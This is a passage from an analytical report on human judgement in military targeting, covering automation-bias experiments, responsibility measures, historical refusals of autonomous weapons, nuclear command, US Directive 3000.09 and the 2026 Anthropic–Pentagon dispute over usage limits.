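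Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much stronger effects. Their participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it showed enemies or civilians. After a robot gave its opinion, they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random, and it disagreed half the time regardless of the correct answer.

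| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Correct before the robot spoke | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when it disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

"Overtrust" may be a little harsh, even though the researchers had reminded participants that mistakes could kill children and the robot had told them it was fallible. Participants never learned whether an answer had been right, so they could not discover that the robot was guessing. Someone who is wrong about a third of the time and unsure of her memory has some reason to listen to a partner built for the task, and those who changed their answers had been less confident in them at the start. The experiment still shows how easily a machine that is only guessing can influence a decision to kill. An officer at a console could be influenced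 just as easily, because officers rarely learn who was in the building.

Neither study used soldiers. Horowitz and Kahn defended this by arguing that recognising aircraft from a short guide requires no special expertise, and that fairly junior personnel do such work. They tested this argument with Laura Resnick Samotin in 2025, giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and comparing them with 702 members of the original sample who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could always check the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the civilians in 9.0%. The advice was wrong in only about half of those trials. In that half, after adjusting for differences between the groups, the rates were about 8% and 18%.

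The paper also reports that the cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials, almost the same as the civilians' 45.1%, and interprets this as distrust of algorithms. That is probably an overstatement. The number of trials matches the number of easier rounds with any AI advice, so the count appears to include cadets who already had the right answer and kept it.

Training is a plausible reason for the cadets' better results, but the study doesn't isolate its effect. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets knew more about AI and did better in the practice rounds. Cadets also aren't serving officers, and Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with sergeants and mid-career officers. They describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In earlier surveys they cite, American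 military respondents trusted AI in theory and held conservative views on how to use and supervise it. Those views may not predict how the same people would act when tired and with many targets left to review.

In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of military ethical decisions, participants who received moral advice from a robot often questioned its standing to give any. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote, and none mentioned following it blindly. Holbrook's participants deferred readily, but on the factual question of what an image had contained. People may well resist a machine's advice on whether killing is right but accept its identification of a building as a barracks, even though that identification often settles the moral question.

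Experiments on lay people therefore show that the tendency exists and help identify what makes it stronger, such as a hard task or low confidence. They cannot show how often a trained crew would make these errors. The rate could be lower, as with the cadets, or higher if an army trains its crews to trust the machine, as the Patriot crew's army did. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

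None of these experiments tested errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Participants could only make errors of commission, in which people follow a bad suggestion. The officials' account of Minab describes an error of omission, in which staff took the absence of a warning to mean that the intelligence was sound.

### How much of the outcome the machine leaves unexplained

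In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, two engineers at Tel Aviv University propose a way to express a person's part in such a system as a number (Douer and Meyer, 2018). The number measures how uncertain an observer would still be about the outcome if she already knew everything the machine had produced. The person has contributed nothing if the machine's output lets the observer predict every strike, and has determined everything if the output doesn't help her predict the strikes at all.

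They measure uncertainty by entropy, written H. For a set of possible outcomes with probabilities p, it is minus the sum of p × log₂ p. With Z for what the whole system does and Y for what the machine produces, the person's share is

Responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

The top line is the uncertainty about the outcome once the machine's output is known, and the bottom line is the uncertainty without that knowledge.

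Take an officer who must attack or hold fire. Suppose that both actions are equally common, and that she follows the software 98% of the time, whichever it recommends. Then

H(Z) = −(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.5) = 1

H(Z | Y) = −(0.98 × log₂ 0.98 + 0.02 × log₂ 0.02) ≈ 0.029 + 0.113 ≈ 0.14

Her share is about 14%. It is more than 2% because entropy weights each outcome by how surprising it is, and she rarely departs from the machine's advice. If she followed the software 90% of the time, her share would be 47%, and at 99.9% it would be about 1%.

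Douer and Meyer conclude that a person's share of responsibility is often low even when she performs major functions, and that a policy of keeping humans in the loop can therefore mislead. This is a useful warning against treating a signature as proof of control. But their model assumes that the system behaves consistently over time and that analysts know all the relevant probabilities, which is seldom true in war.

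Even a perfect measurement would not show who has moral authority, meaning the standing to make the final judgement. Two officers could each agree with the software 98% of the time, one by approving whatever appears and the other by spending an hour on every target, consulting separate sources, and finding that the software is usually right. Both would score 14%, although only the second is exercising judgement. An officer who ignored the software and tossed a coin would score 100%.

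Holbrook's online participants are a real example. Their final answer matched the robot's about 83% of the time, counting the trials in which it agreed with them. If the two answers were equally common, that gives the participants a share of roughly two-thirds. They did worse than chance when the robot disagreed with them, even though a share that large sounds like substantial human control.

The measure also attributes everything in the machine's output to the machine, including the threshold and the civilian limit that a commander chose, so it counts her influence as automation even though she may have shaped the list more than anyone. Because the share is an average over many decisions, it cannot distinguish an officer whose 2% of refusals include the school from one whose refusals are random. Douer and Meyer themselves separate causal responsibility from role, legal and moral responsibility.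 A hacker who corrupted the database would have a large effect on who died but no authority to decide it, while a general keeps her authority to stop a strike even in a year when she never uses it. A very low share is a reason to ask whether the officer is really judging, which can only be answered by examining what she does before she approves a strike.

### Whether anyone chooses the drift

Identifiable people created many of the conditions that weaken review. If +972's sources are right, somebody in the Israeli army gave sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists, and if the Washington Post is right, somebody set the level of confidence required for a strike. Somebody cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, and the administration ordered the opening assault on Iran. Kahn and colleagues argue that if an army instructs its personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the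 resulting errors should be attributed to the senior people who wrote the instruction rather than to operator bias.

The expectation that Maven would catch stale intelligence is different, because nobody seems to have ordered it. People familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government was responsible for data quality, but that users can come to expect more of an AI system than its formal role covers. Such expectations grow through use. According to the Washington Post's sources, the combination of Maven and Claude went from development to daily use across much of the US military in about a year. An officer who joins a headquarters where everyone already relies on the software learns to rely on it too, and may never get a chance to decide otherwise. This is Bimber's account of unintended consequences, reinforced by what Hughes calls momentum.

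Whether it is a choice depends on whether anyone could have noticed and corrected it, and armed forces have ways to notice. A headquarters can record how long each review takes and how often officers say no. It can also add invented targets with obvious faults to the list and count how many the reviewers approve, much as airports test security staff by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's recommendation, and a software designer could build in that step.

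An army that has not thought of such checks has drifted into giving machines authority, but one that knows about them and declines to use them, or sees a refusal rate near zero and carries on, has chosen to do so, even if no document records the decision. The Pentagon was closer to drifting before Minab than it is now. The checks take time and staff, however, and a commander ordered to hit a thousand targets in a day will have little of either to spare, so whoever sets that pace also does much to determine how carefully anyone can review the targets.

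## Delegation that states refused, limited or reversed

States can resist the pressure to automate. In 1997, most states agreed to give up landmines, even though these weapons reliably hit victims without a person choosing them. Since 2025, some of those states have reversed their decision.

### Landmines

An antipersonnel mine is about the simplest machine that attacks without an order. In the 1990s most armies had these mines, which were cheap and effective. But the Mine Ban Treaty, signed in Ottawa in 1997, forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer them.

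The treaty defines a mine by its trigger. The ban covers devices designed to explode through "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". A member may therefore keep a Claymore, which sprays steel balls, if a watching soldier sets it off, but not if a tripwire does. For this one type of weapon, governments came close to outlawing attacks with no person in the loop. Campaigners were mostly concerned about the farmers and children who lost legs years after a war had ended, but those injuries happened because a mine explodes no matter who steps on it. Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International, in Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu*, calls mines "deaf" and "blind".

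The United States, Russia and China never joined the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) recounts how Russia's western neighbours did join, mostly some years after the treaty was adopted, and began to reconsider after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia recommended leaving, saying their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" to defend NATO's eastern flank (quoted in JURIST, *Poland, Baltic states recommend withdrawing from Ottawa Convention over security concerns*, 2025). Finland gave similar reasons for leaving. All five states have since left. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) gives the dates on which each state gave notice, and the mine-clearance charity MAG gives the dates on which their membership ended.

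| State | Ratified or acceded | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

No humanitarian disarmament treaty had lost as many members as the Mine Ban Treaty, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026). Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines, and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028, according to *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (The National, 2026). Finland had destroyed about a million mines under the treaty.

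Ukraine could not leave the Mine Ban Treaty while it was at war, because a withdrawal does not take effect until the departing state has stopped fighting. In July 2025 it announced instead that it would "suspend" the treaty until the war ended. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) calls this unlawful and says that Ukraine has since made and used new mines, including types that drones deliver.

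States gave up mines and took them back for political reasons. Engineering explains very little of the change, since a mine in 2025 does much the same thing as a mine in 1997. A determinist can reply that the refusal lasted only until a serious threat appeared, and Ukraine's conduct is good evidence for that. But the treaty still binds 162 countries, Lebanon joined in the middle of a conflict, and the five countries that left were not themselves at war. It is also unclear how badly those five needed mines. Ploszka campaigns against mines, but it was fair of him to ask for data showing that they had stopped Russian troops in Ukraine. He says nobody produced any during Poland's withdrawal.

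The ban also had some influence on countries outside it. The United States never joined but limited its use of mines for years, until the Trump administration reversed those limits in 2025 (Common Dreams, *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*, 2026).

### Weapons that went looking for a target

In the early 1980s the US Navy put an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk cruise missile into service. It could fly about 450 kilometres, far beyond the horizon of the ship that launched it, then search the area with its own radar and attack a ship it found. At roughly 900 kilometres an hour, the flight took half an hour. A warship making 30 knots covers about 28 kilometres in that time, in any direction its captain likes, so the target could be anywhere in a circle of

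π × 28² ≈ 2,500 square kilometres

The US Navy withdrew the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile in the 1990s, apparently without ever having fired one in combat. The Soviet fleet it was meant to sink had largely stopped going to sea. Captains had also never much liked firing an expensive missile into a search area where there might be a tanker or a neutral warship, and nobody could call the missile back. Doctrine and captains' distrust of the missile together seem to explain the decision. Ethics played an indirect part, since captains distrusted the missile partly because they feared sinking the wrong ship.

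The Navy has since partly returned to this approach. Its Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, in service since about 2018, also finds its target at the end of a long flight, though officially it attacks only a ship that a person has chosen.

The US Air Force's Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, would have done the same over land. Lockheed Martin developed it around the turn of the century as a small jet-powered munition that would circle a battlefield, scan the ground with a laser, compare the shapes it found with stored models of tanks and missile launchers, and attack a match. The Air Force dropped it in the 2000s without fielding it. Unit price is an unlikely reason, since the munition was meant to be cheap, though it still had to compete with other weapons for funding. Officers' unease about a munition that would select vehicles without human supervision probably mattered more. Lockheed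 Martin's next similar design had a data link. The public record is thin, however, so this case is weak evidence.

Israel, by contrast, fielded a weapon that attacks without anyone's approval. The Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries developed in the 1980s, circles for hours, searches for the signal of an enemy air-defence radar and dives on the transmitter. Israel also sold it to countries including China, India, South Korea and Turkey. In 2005 the United States pressed Israel not to upgrade China's Harpies, but its objection was to China as a customer rather than to the weapon's autonomy.

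Two allies with comparable engineers therefore reached opposite decisions, which is hard to explain by strict technological determinism, though much of the difference comes from the targets. A radar reveals its position by transmitting, and its signal is usually distinctive, whereas large ships look much alike to a missile's radar. A fairer comparison for the Harpy is Tacit Rainbow, an American loitering missile also meant to hunt radars, which the Pentagon cancelled in 1991 after delays and rising costs. So one state bought this kind of weapon and another did not, mainly because of money and technical trouble, and there is little sign that moral concerns played a part.

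Human control does not always decline as weapons develop. The Harop, a descendant of the Harpy, carries a camera and lets an operator choose the target and break off the attack. Putting a person back was a practical decision by its makers, because a weapon that only detects radar signals is useless against targets that don't emit them.

### Nuclear launch

The Soviet Union came closer to automating nuclear retaliation than any other state is known to have done. Its Perimeter system, often called the Dead Hand, went on duty in 1985, according to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*. Somebody in authority first had to switch it on, presumably in a crisis. Sensors then monitored for tremors, flashes and jumps in air pressure that would indicate nuclear explosions. If they detected any, the system checked its line to the General Staff. If the line worked, commanders were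 still alive to give orders, and Perimeter would stand down. Otherwise, it transferred launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, which summarises a 2009 Wired investigation, says that this could be a senior minister or a 25-year-old junior officer.

If the people in the bunker chose to retaliate, they would fire command missiles that broadcast launch codes in flight, and the surviving nuclear missiles would launch even if their crews were dead.

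Perimeter automated the gathering of evidence, the transfer of authority and the delivery of the order, but not the decision to launch. Beudot writes that three duty officers made that decision, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes a single man with a button. The system also removed a human check by bypassing the missile crews, who could have refused an order to launch.

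The designers of Perimeter could have connected its sensors directly to the command missiles. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), a history of the Cold War arms race, the journalist David Hoffman reports that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but decided against it. They seem to have done so because they did not trust it, though the evidence is mostly insiders' recollections. One of those insiders was Valery Yarynich, a veteran of the Soviet missile forces who came to doubt the systems he had spent his career perfecting. An essay about him in West Hawaii Today (2012) reports his view that keeping Perimeter secret was "utter stupidity", because it could deter only an enemy who knew about it.

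A duty officer in such a bunker, cut off from Moscow and with instruments registering explosions overhead, could perhaps exercise little judgement. But Perimeter's automation may have given leaders more time to think, because they had less reason to launch at the first warning if they could count on retaliation after their own deaths.

Warnings can be wrong. On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system signalled that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new and unreliable. Ground radars also showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the alarm.

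Petrov later put the odds that the warning was real at about even. He could reject it because he had a second source and some idea of what a real attack would look like, both of which the Patriot crew in 2003 largely lacked. Retellings have exaggerated the story. Petrov's job was to report, not to launch, and his superiors might have caught the mistake if he had reported an attack. Perimeter would not have acted on a satellite warning alone even if it had been running, since it needed signs of explosions on the ground. Still, an automatic link from the satellites to the missiles would have been catastrophic that night.

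On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had never said so before, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reports that two months earlier China had declined to join about 60 countries in a similar pledge at a summit in Seoul. China had taken some persuading, although Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, later conceded in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the statement may sound like an easy one to agree on.

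The statement is not a treaty and has no provision for inspections. Neither government appears to have repudiated it, but both have avoided anything firmer. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* reports that the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it and China abstained. Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves first, and the three Western powers complained that the text ignored the benefits of AI. At the 2026 review of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, language on AI in nuclear command was removed from the chair's draft. InDepthNews says only Russia had opposed that language.

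Despite these votes, all five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises have endorsed human control in some form, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The resolution covered the whole apparatus of command, control and communications, while the Lima statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. American law makes a similar distinction. The defence act for 2025 permits AI in early warning but reserves the final authorisation for people, according to Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*. A Senate bill of 2026 also has a nuclear clause. But the error Petrov caught was in early warning, and a president with full control of the decision could still order a launch because of a false alarm.

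After President Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had reached a wider understanding. In one interview, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that "no major military operation" should begin without a person. A single drone strike on a truck without human involvement would break the first promise but not the second. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found neither promise in any written statement from the talks.

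### Blinding lasers

Governments banned blinding lasers before armies had used them widely. In October 1995 members of the CCW adopted a protocol against laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. The US Army had already been preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser, and a Chinese company was advertising a laser weapon for export. In September 1995 the Pentagon renounced lasers meant to blind, and the Army cancelled its programme.

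Revulsion was a major reason states banned blinding lasers. The ICRC and eye doctors described what it would mean to send thousands of young men home blind. Self-interest also helped, because a guerrilla with a cheap laser could blind a pilot who had been expensive to train. Armies also gave up fairly little. The protocol allows lasers that measure distance, guide bombs or damage an enemy's sensors, and the ban does not cover blindness that these devices cause by accident.

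The ban on blinding lasers is useful evidence about timing because states adopted it before any army had built its training around the weapon or any large industry depended on it. Hughes's theory of technological momentum predicts that refusal is easiest at this stage. The ban provides no direct evidence about delegation, since a soldier operates the laser.

### Whether states give up only what they can spare

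| Case | Capability available | Decision taken | Main reason | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipersonnel mines | In wide use for decades | Most states banned them in 1997 | Ethics | Five states left in 2025–26, and Ukraine uses mines again |
| Anti-ship Tomahawk | In service from the early 1980s | US Navy withdrew it in the 1990s | Doctrine and trust | Partial, with a newer missile |
| LOCAAS | In development around 2000 | US Air Force dropped it | Probably trust, perhaps budgets | The programme never returned |
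| Harpy | From the 1980s | Israel fielded and exported it | Doctrine (the need to destroy radars) | Partial, as the later Harop has an operator |
| Automatic nuclear launch | Most of the parts by 1985 | Soviet Union left the launch to duty officers | Trust | None known |
| Blinding lasers | First products by 1995 | CCW members banned them | Ethics and self-interest | None known |

This table may give too hopeful a picture, because governments may ban only the weapons they can do without. If so, the bans that lasted are poor evidence about whether a ban on a weapon that armies badly want would last.

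Much of the table fits the suspicion that states give up weapons only when they have little military use. A 1996 ICRC study, supported by retired officers, found that antipersonnel mines had limited military value and that their human cost far outweighed it. Several powers that rated mines more highly stayed out of the treaty banning them. States also banned blinding lasers, which did little that a rifle could not. The Harpy spared pilots from flying into range of enemy missiles, and it went into service. Five of Russia's neighbours left the mine ban treaty after Russia made mines look useful again.

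The objection can become circular. Critics can take a ban's survival as proof that the weapon was useless and its collapse as proof that the weapon was valuable, so no outcome could count against them. A proper test needs a measure of the weapon's value from before the ban, and Finland's case comes close to providing one. Finland shares a border of some 1,300 kilometres with Russia, kept about a million mines for most of the treaty's first fifteen years, and was among the last countries in Europe to join. Its army clearly valued the weapon. Finland still gave it up, and left the treaty only after well over a decade, when Russia had attacked Ukraine. This suggests that states will sometimes give up a weapon they value, but may leave the ban when they are frightened.

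A weapon's usefulness also depends partly on the rules an armed force sets itself. The anti-ship Tomahawk was a poor weapon for a navy that wanted to know which ship it would hit, but it would have been much more useful to one willing to sink an occasional tanker by mistake. When American officers decided that the missile was not worth keeping, their judgment of its military value therefore depended partly on a moral standard.

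Perimeter suggests that the objection should rest on how much an armed force gains by removing the person from a decision, which may be little even when the weapon is indispensable. No weapon matters more to the states that own it than the nuclear missile, yet they lose little by keeping a person in the launch decision, at most a few minutes in a war that is already lost. In Ukraine, armies gain a great deal from terminal guidance and, for now, much less from letting software choose the target. They would therefore lose less from a ban on automatic target selection than from a ban on terminal guidance, but that loss would grow as the software improves and jammers cut more links.

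## National policies on human judgement and companies that set limits

No treaty or American statute stops the United States from fielding a conventional weapon that chooses its own targets. The main limit is an internal Pentagon rule, Directive 3000.09, which the defence secretary can rewrite. In 2026 President Donald Trump ordered him to do so, and a Senate committee tried to put parts of the rule into law. The AI company Anthropic went to court that year after the Pentagon blacklisted it in a dispute over limits the company had set.

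### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the directive in November 2012, according to a Congressional Research Service primer (2026). The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, quoted its purpose at the time, which was to reduce failures "that could lead to unintended engagements", meaning attacks. The Pentagon was thinking of failures caused by, for example, human error, faulty code, lost communications and enemy hacking. The directive therefore began as a safety rule for weapons that might malfunction, and it does not settle whether a machine that works perfectly should decide whom to kill.

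The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* mainly requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon that chooses its own targets also needs approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve development. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The officials must be satisfied that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. They also need realistic test results and a legal review.

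This senior review does not apply to a weapon that attacks only targets a person has selected, or to a supervised defence such as Phalanx when it protects a ship or base against incoming missiles. The exemption for supervised defences covers attacks on objects but not on people, so a weapon built to pick out human targets has to go before the senior officials, who may approve it. The deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent. Under the 2012 text, a drone whose operator normally picks its targets must not start picking its own if it loses contact, for example because of jamming.

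The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, because it requires only "appropriate" human judgement. American diplomats told other governments in 2018 that the term is flexible, that no single level of judgement suits every weapon, and that judgement need not mean manual control. On that reading, an officer who sets a weapon to attack tanks in one valley for one hour may have exercised all the judgement the directive requires, even if nobody can recall the weapon afterwards.

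The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. According to Breaking Defense, the text grew from 15 pages to 24 and gained ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group to oversee reviews, but no major new limits. Michael Horowitz, who ran the responsible Pentagon office at the time and published experiments on automation bias later that year, told Breaking Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that little had changed and called the revision an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

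A flexible standard is defensible, since a rule strict enough for a drone over a town would rule out a gun that has ten seconds to stop a missile. But the officials who decide how much human judgement is appropriate work for the department that wants the weapon, and they do not have to publish their reasons.

The directive covers only weapons, and most targeting software is not a weapon. Maven proposed targets in Iran without going through the directive's review, which was meant for weapons such as a drone that selects a single truck. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system. That would close the gap, but three already busy officials would also have to review many ordinary programs.

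### Doctrine, memorandum, bill and command

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, the manual on how American forces decide what to attack, but did not release it. Bloomberg reporters reviewed a copy, and NDTV carried their account in June. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move people from in the loop to on the loop. One sentence goes further, warning that the speed of future war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

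This is Adams's argument from speed and rivalry in an official manual, qualified only by the word "may". The manual also warns against over-reliance on AI and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" without supplying any. Doctrine cannot approve a weapon, so a completely autonomous one would still need the senior review. But officers plan and train from doctrine, and those who learn to expect such weapons will probably ask for them.

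Asked about the manual, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This can be true now while the doctrine describes the future, but it is hard to reconcile with Phalanx, which in automatic mode selects and shoots at missiles with nobody in the loop. The official may not have counted Phalanx as AI, or its shots as critical decisions. Commanders can also be in charge of a decision while spending very little time on it, as the pace of strikes on Iran suggests.

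In February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied wanting "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. His denial is consistent with the April doctrine only if switching a weapon on counts as human involvement.

On 5 June Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. CSIS notes that the stated aim is to keep pace with AI's capabilities. The reviews could tighten the rules as easily as loosen them, but a rule that officials must keep adjusting to the technology does little to restrain it.

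Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the update was still pending in late July, and that officials and experts disagreed even about what "autonomous weapons" meant. The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December. It may be late, or the department may have kept it internal, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Until a new text appears, outsiders cannot know whether the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has survived.

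The Senate Armed Services Committee took a different route. In June it finished a draft of the annual defence act with a set of rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, which the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes in detail. Two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had written most of the text, and the Republican majority accepted it. The draft keeps the directive's phrase about human judgement but spells out what it means:

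- Human operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene, end its operation and take manual control, and they must receive enough data to do so.
- The system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
- The Pentagon's independent testers must check that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.
- The Pentagon must keep a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
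- AI may not take the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

A strict reading of the rule on intervention would exclude a drone that searches for trucks beyond the reach of any radio link, because nobody could end its operation. A lenient lawyer might argue that the drone allows for intervention whenever its link works. The directive has no rule on intervention. The record-keeping rule could matter just as much, because outsiders still cannot determine who chose the targets in Gaza or what the Hornet's software does over Russia.

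The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies and left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. The testing office that the draft relies on faced a proposed two-thirds budget cut.

The Senate text probably had not become law by the end of November. It would also create a command for robotics and autonomous systems, and a Pentagon memo dated 30 November still included plans in case Congress passed no law on the command. Vincent (2026) obtained the memo for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced the command on 30 September, but a new unified command needs authority from Congress. The memo's signatories wrote that Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not grant that authority. They want an initial version of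 the command working by 1 October 2027.

The command has "autonomous" in its name, but its mission is to build cheap unmanned systems in large numbers and bring them into all the services. An unmanned drone may still have a pilot choosing every target. The command matters more as a source of what Hughes called momentum. Under the memo, officials had until 4 December to direct the services on career fields for robotics, and until 7 January to propose a four-star commander. Once thousands of people have careers in such a command, a later secretary who wants fewer of these weapons will have to overrule them.

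### Britain, China and Israel

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the British defence ministry's policy, opposes weapons that work without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life. Unlike the American directive, it rules out a class of weapons, but the human involvement can consist of setting a weapon's limits beforehand. An officer who sets a munition to attack tanks in one valley could therefore comply with both countries' policies.

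China has published no counterpart to the American directive. In a 2018 paper for other governments, it listed five features of the autonomous weapons that concerned it, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it can learn to do more than people expected. Few generals would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would barely constrain China's army. A later Chinese paper divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones, and other official statements call for human control. These papers and statements don't show what a Chinese officer must do before a drone attacks.

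Israel has not published a detailed directive either. Its diplomats have argued that existing law is enough, and their language on human judgement is close to the American wording. +972's sources disputed the Israeli army's claim that analysts verify every target.

Similar choices by rivals with different institutions would support determinism. All four governments have worded their policies to leave themselves free to automate, but keeping that option open commits them to little and is poor evidence that they will all use it in the same way. The United States has gone furthest in publishing a procedure, which requires named officials to sign, so it may also be the easiest of the four to catch breaking its own rules.

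### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon adopted a version for national security work, Claude Gov, in March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts both sides accept. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those exclusions in place, the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

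In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered similar wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services, so the demand no longer applied only to Anthropic.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each exclusion. He argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He told the Pentagon that the limits came from knowing how the models behave, not from second-guessing military operations. Anthropic also maintained that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

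Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns or would ever hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel firms to meet defence needs.

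Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. Formal notices followed on 4 March under two laws. The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting* notes that the label had never before been publicly applied to an American company under the first law.

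Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote the memo that justified the decision. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, and that it wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that, at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. If he remembered correctly, this is the strongest fact in the Pentagon's favour, because no commander would want to call a supplier during a battle. The judge in California read the remark as an offer to allow exceptions and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operations.

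Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. Before the blacklisting, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

### Two designations, two rulings

Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court, as the two laws require, and the courts came to opposite results.

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
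|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes, and malice is unnecessary |
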